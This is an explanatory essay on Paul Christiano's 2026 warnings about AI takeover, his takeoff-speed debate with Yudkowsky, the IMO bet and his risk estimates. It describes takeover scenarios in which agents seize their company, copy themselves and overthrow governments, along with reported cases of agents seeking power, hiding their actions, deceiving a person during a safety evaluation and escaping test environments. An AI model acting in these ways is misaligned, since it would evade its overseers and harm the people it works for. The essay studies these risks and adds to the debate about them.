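In his Toronto lectures of November 2026, part of an annual series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions that matter on Earth (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He said that neither he nor Donald Trump could stop such systems, any more than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that even if nobody did, people would no longer govern themselves.

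The setting has also changed since 2019, when he was mainly describing AI spread throughout the economy. He is now most worried about AI companies automating their own research. This could set off an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. He told Patel that people would quite likely lose control of the systems at some point in a rapid explosion. He also doubted that the companies were assessing risks well enough to notice in time. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation's board.

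In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) summarises the scenario from that interview, in which AI agents gain control of the company running them, copy themselves elsewhere and spread through internet infrastructure until they can overthrow the government. Humans might help them. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that such a system could recruit allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the technology companies or the government itself.

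Weak security makes it harder to pause AI development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. A company that sees alarming behaviour from its AI may want to pause. But if a hostile country has already stolen the technology, the US government has to choose between continuing work it considers dangerous and pausing while the other country goes ahead. Christiano thinks this is one of the most likely routes to disaster.

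Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, sees little new in this apart from the dates. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he writes that the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. The 2019 essay partly supports Mowshowitz's view. In it, Christiano wrote that if progress were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotyped picture, because companies would have less time to deploy AI widely. The same basic problems would then arise inside an AI lab.

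The selection argument carries over easily, since an influence-seeking research agent can score well by doing good research. A correlated failure may even be easier to imagine inside one company, where many agents could be copies of the same model and share its faults. But much of the slow failure story no longer applies if the dangerous period lasts a few months, because AI wouldn't have time to corrupt policing and lawmaking one measure at a time.

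### What AI agents have done so far

Christiano told the Toronto audience that the past three to six months resembled what one might expect shortly before something really bad happened (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In his September statement on reinforcement learning, he had also mentioned agents that seek power and hide what they have done, and wrote that recent incidents showed this was more than a theoretical possibility (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI新董事严厉警告*).

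The evidence that testing is difficult is fairly strong. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, because the model had failed in ways that the company's existing tests did not capture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new tests and closer monitoring before restoring limited access. This fits the early phase of the 2019 story, when people can still notice and repair failures. It doesn't show that the model wanted influence, or that repairs will keep working on more capable models.

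*‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that in Toronto Christiano also described a safety evaluation in which an AI agent deceived a person who stood in the way of its task. That supports his claim that agents may hide what they do and work around human control. But people had given the agent the task, so the case gives little evidence about whether training produces agents that still want power after a task ends. Neither case shows that many systems would turn against people at once, as a correlated failure would require.

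In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), Jake Steckler accepts that agents escaping their test environments and hacking companies are a serious concern, but he doubts that they foreshadow AI overthrowing governments by military force. He thinks such power is much harder to seize than many safety researchers suppose. He also worries that dramatic scenarios will put off the officials who could deal with nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in weapons. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote ARC's first report with Christiano, has a possible answer to his doubts about a military takeover. She argues that by the time agents control an AI company, governments and their armed forces may already depend on the systems it runs.

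## How fast does he expect AI to advance, and how likely is disaster?

How much warning people would get depends partly on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, which the world economy has never reached. It now grows by about 3% a year and takes some 23 years to double.

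His basic argument is that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a good one. Before anyone has AI that could double the economy in a year, someone will probably have AI that could make it grow by 50% in a year, and he thought the gap between the two would probably be several years. Developers are competing to make AI useful, so they will put the weaker version to use. He argued that most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

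### The case for a sudden jump

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful system has a slightly weaker predecessor but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as much effect. He said that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, the same pile almost could, but nobody had got much power out of the earlier experiments. He also said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

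He didn't expect weaker AI to show up in economic statistics either. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. An AI that can hide most of what it does also has a reason to behave well until it can hide everything. So he expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI strong enough to bypass these obstacles killed everyone.

Christiano thought the chimpanzee comparison was weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science or build technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would already be very useful. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might develop differently from primates, but gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress. He argued that a few genetic changes made human thinking far more general, so at least one such jump was possible.

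They also disagreed about AI that improves itself. Christiano expected AI to get steadily better at research and to take over from human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, since a much faster AI would have taken over earlier. This is a good argument about the moment of handover, but it has little bearing on the months that follow.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Christiano agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky on more than their reputations suggest. He thought there was a good chance that AI would seize control abruptly, in something like a coup. He also thought that once AI was having large effects, the world would probably become unrecognisable within years, possibly months. He didn't think people could count on getting an obvious warning, or on responding sensibly if one came.

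Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments, whereas Yudkowsky often wrote as though they could learn nothing from failures until it was too late. Christiano also argued that AI able to double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research. He pointed out that training rewards impressive work and so selects against the systems Yudkowsky pictured, which would hide their abilities while they waited for an opportunity. He called Yudkowsky's position on sudden jumps "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

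On whether people could judge that alignment research, Christiano argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. His work on eliciting latent knowledge is about the exceptions.

### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction that would separate their views before it was too late to matter. They settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for the best school-age mathematicians, in which Christiano competed in 2008. He wrote up the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

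Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at an International Math Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025, counting only AI built before that year's contest. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, but his estimate was for AI having the technical ability by the end of 2025. Christiano later treated that estimate as exactly 16%. In a clarification for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he asked that the AI be required to be "built before the IMO". He also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, with a rule for deciding which problem that was.

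In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model worked under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither model solved problem six, the hardest under his rule, so his other forecast held.

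Christiano had agreed in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for a win, because he had given the outcome twice the probability:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome a 92% chance and his opponent had given it 84%. One bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to a rival who started with equal weight, but Christiano said it would also be reasonable not to update much, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

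Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one. That problem was far harder than anything AI had solved, and the other five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. A Google system had solved four of the six problems in 2024, and by May 2025 another had solved a fairly hard problem from the American olympiad. That looks more like quick, steady progress than a jump. Christiano had underestimated how soon AI would get good at competition mathematics, but Yudkowsky's win is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's account of how AI improves.

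Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

### When AI does the research

In his September 2026 statement, Christiano wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within several months or several years. In the six months after that, algorithms might improve more than they have since the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. That would happen only if better AI sped up research enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

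A toy model shows what "strong enough" means. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of computers. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more work. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, with twice as many researchers to do it. So the time it takes changes by this factor:

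2^(1/r) / 2

If the first doubling takes three months, the next ones go like this. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about ten months, so in reality some other limit would have to hold progress back.

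Even that is too slow at first for Christiano's six months, because it would allow fewer than three doublings in that time. If efficiency had doubled once a year since 2017, it would have doubled nine times. To fit nine more doublings into six months with r at 2, the first would have to take less than two months. So his claim requires very fast research at the start as well as a strong feedback loop.

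Christiano gave no value for r. He wrote that the existing evidence is very uncertain but suggests that the loop might be strong enough. AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments, which he had earlier listed as one reason why doubling research labour does not double progress.

### Would this still be a slow takeoff?

If superintelligence arrived as soon as Christiano fears, the takeoff probably wouldn't count as slow by his 2018 definition, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. World output is nowhere near doubling over any four-year period that ends in 2027. The takeoff could still count as slow if factories and power plants took so long to build that the four-year doubling came first even after superintelligence arrived.

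The definition had worried people before. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually but remain a small part of the economy until just before it took over. Christiano replied with a simple case in which AI can replace people completely and its output triples every year. If people produce 100 units a year, the economy first doubles in one year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from barely one unit to 100, so total output had roughly doubled then too. With a little ordinary growth, this just counts as a slow takeoff, but it wouldn't if AI output quadrupled every year.

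In that discussion he raised his probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, but nearly all of the increase came from cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He gave less than a 10% chance to the kind of sudden leap that MIRI researchers described. So takeoff could be fast by the economic definition, and he could still be right that weaker AI would come first and be useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. For anyone trying to regulate AI, the steepness probably matters more than the continuity.

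### The estimates

Christiano has given several sets of numbers, which are easy to mix up because they cover different events, periods and assumptions.

| Date | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover, with no deadline | Includes efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI that people build (part of the 22%) | Same | 15% |
| April 2023 | Later takeover by AI that other AI builds (the rest) | Same | 7% |
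| April 2023 | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | Same | 20% |
| April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | Same | 46% |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| 9 November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | Development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
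| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Full speed, without serious precautions | Significantly more than 10% |
| 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year | No slowing down | About one in three |

The 2023 figures overlap. He split the 20% chance that most humans die into 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, those 9 points, and 15 more for disasters such as permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

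In 2023 Christiano estimated a 15% chance that AI built by people would ever take over. By September 2026 he gave the same probability to a catastrophic loss of control within three years. The events aren't quite identical, but he had clearly come to expect the danger much sooner.

The coin-flip estimate, which Wells reports from the first Toronto lecture, assumes that nobody slows down, so it doesn't mean Christiano's estimate jumped from 15% to 50%. In 2023 he had also put the chance of takeover by AI that people build at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, again with no deadline. Wells adds that Christiano said in the lecture that the risk would be "exceptionally high" even if governments intervened, so his overall three-year figure may have risen since September.

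It is harder to tell whether his one-year estimate rose. In ratio terms, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so what he told Patel in November could fit the September figure. But he had a reason to be more worried, since AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin.

He also told the Toronto audience that most of them were more likely to die from an AI accident than from any other cause. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his claim implies a chance of at least one in five. In 2023 he had put the chance of a takeover killing most people at about half that.

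None of these numbers comes from a model. Christiano said in 2023 that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. In 2026 he wrote that they were a way to communicate roughly how big he thought the problem was. So the difference between 4% and 10% means very little, but moving the danger up to within three years is too big a change to explain by day-to-day variation in his answers.

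Some readers think Christiano's estimates are too low. One responded to the 2023 figures by saying that disaster was at least 95% likely unless society radically changed course. Christiano replied that he had seen no convincing argument that takeover was so likely by default, and that he had little sympathy for confidence in either direction. Other apparent disagreements arise because the estimates assume different conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, which is close to Christiano's estimate of about 50%.

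People who doubt, like Jake Steckler, that AI could overthrow a government would lower every takeover figure. Another reader in 2023 accepted takeover numbers much like Christiano's but thought the world was too robust for the other disasters to be so likely. The reader also suspected that agreeing with Christiano mostly showed how little information such numbers contain. That seems fair, since guesses by people who have read the same arguments don't provide much independent evidence.

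### Slow down now

Christiano's advice doesn't depend on the exact figure. He told Patel that AI companies should immediately stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect their research and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Constantin, he thinks this would take months, possibly six to twelve. Gibbs reports that in Toronto he described slowing down as "not training GPT-7" and said it did not mean abandoning AI. He thinks developers will probably want to slow down in the next year or two anyway, but currently lack the means to do it safely.

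The usual objection to a company pausing is that it will fall behind less careful rivals. Christiano replies that better algorithms don't give much of a lead if a rival can steal them. This is a good argument for fixing security first, but it applies less well to competitors who make the same discoveries themselves. He admits that few people share his view. He also said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one.

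Christiano thinks voluntary restraint is not enough for superintelligence, and that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. In the meantime, companies can slow down on their own, publish evidence about the risks and agree on shared safety standards. A podcast summary by Reed includes an estimate that fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially.

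Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and that his expertise could help its safety committee. He wrote that he was not endorsing or criticizing the company's safety practices by joining, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

A month later, in October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post called "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". His advice conflicts with the earlier position less than it seems to, because he was addressing employees, not board members. Reed's summary makes a similar case, that alignment researchers inside AI companies face diminishing returns and could do more in government or independent nonprofits.

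But the same worry applies to board members, because a respected critic on the board can make a company look safer than it is. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, argues that Christiano's position at OpenAI undermines his warnings. The warnings could still be true, and someone who believed them might well want a seat on the safety committee. Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, his joining the board shouldn't count in OpenAI's favour until the committee changes what the company does.
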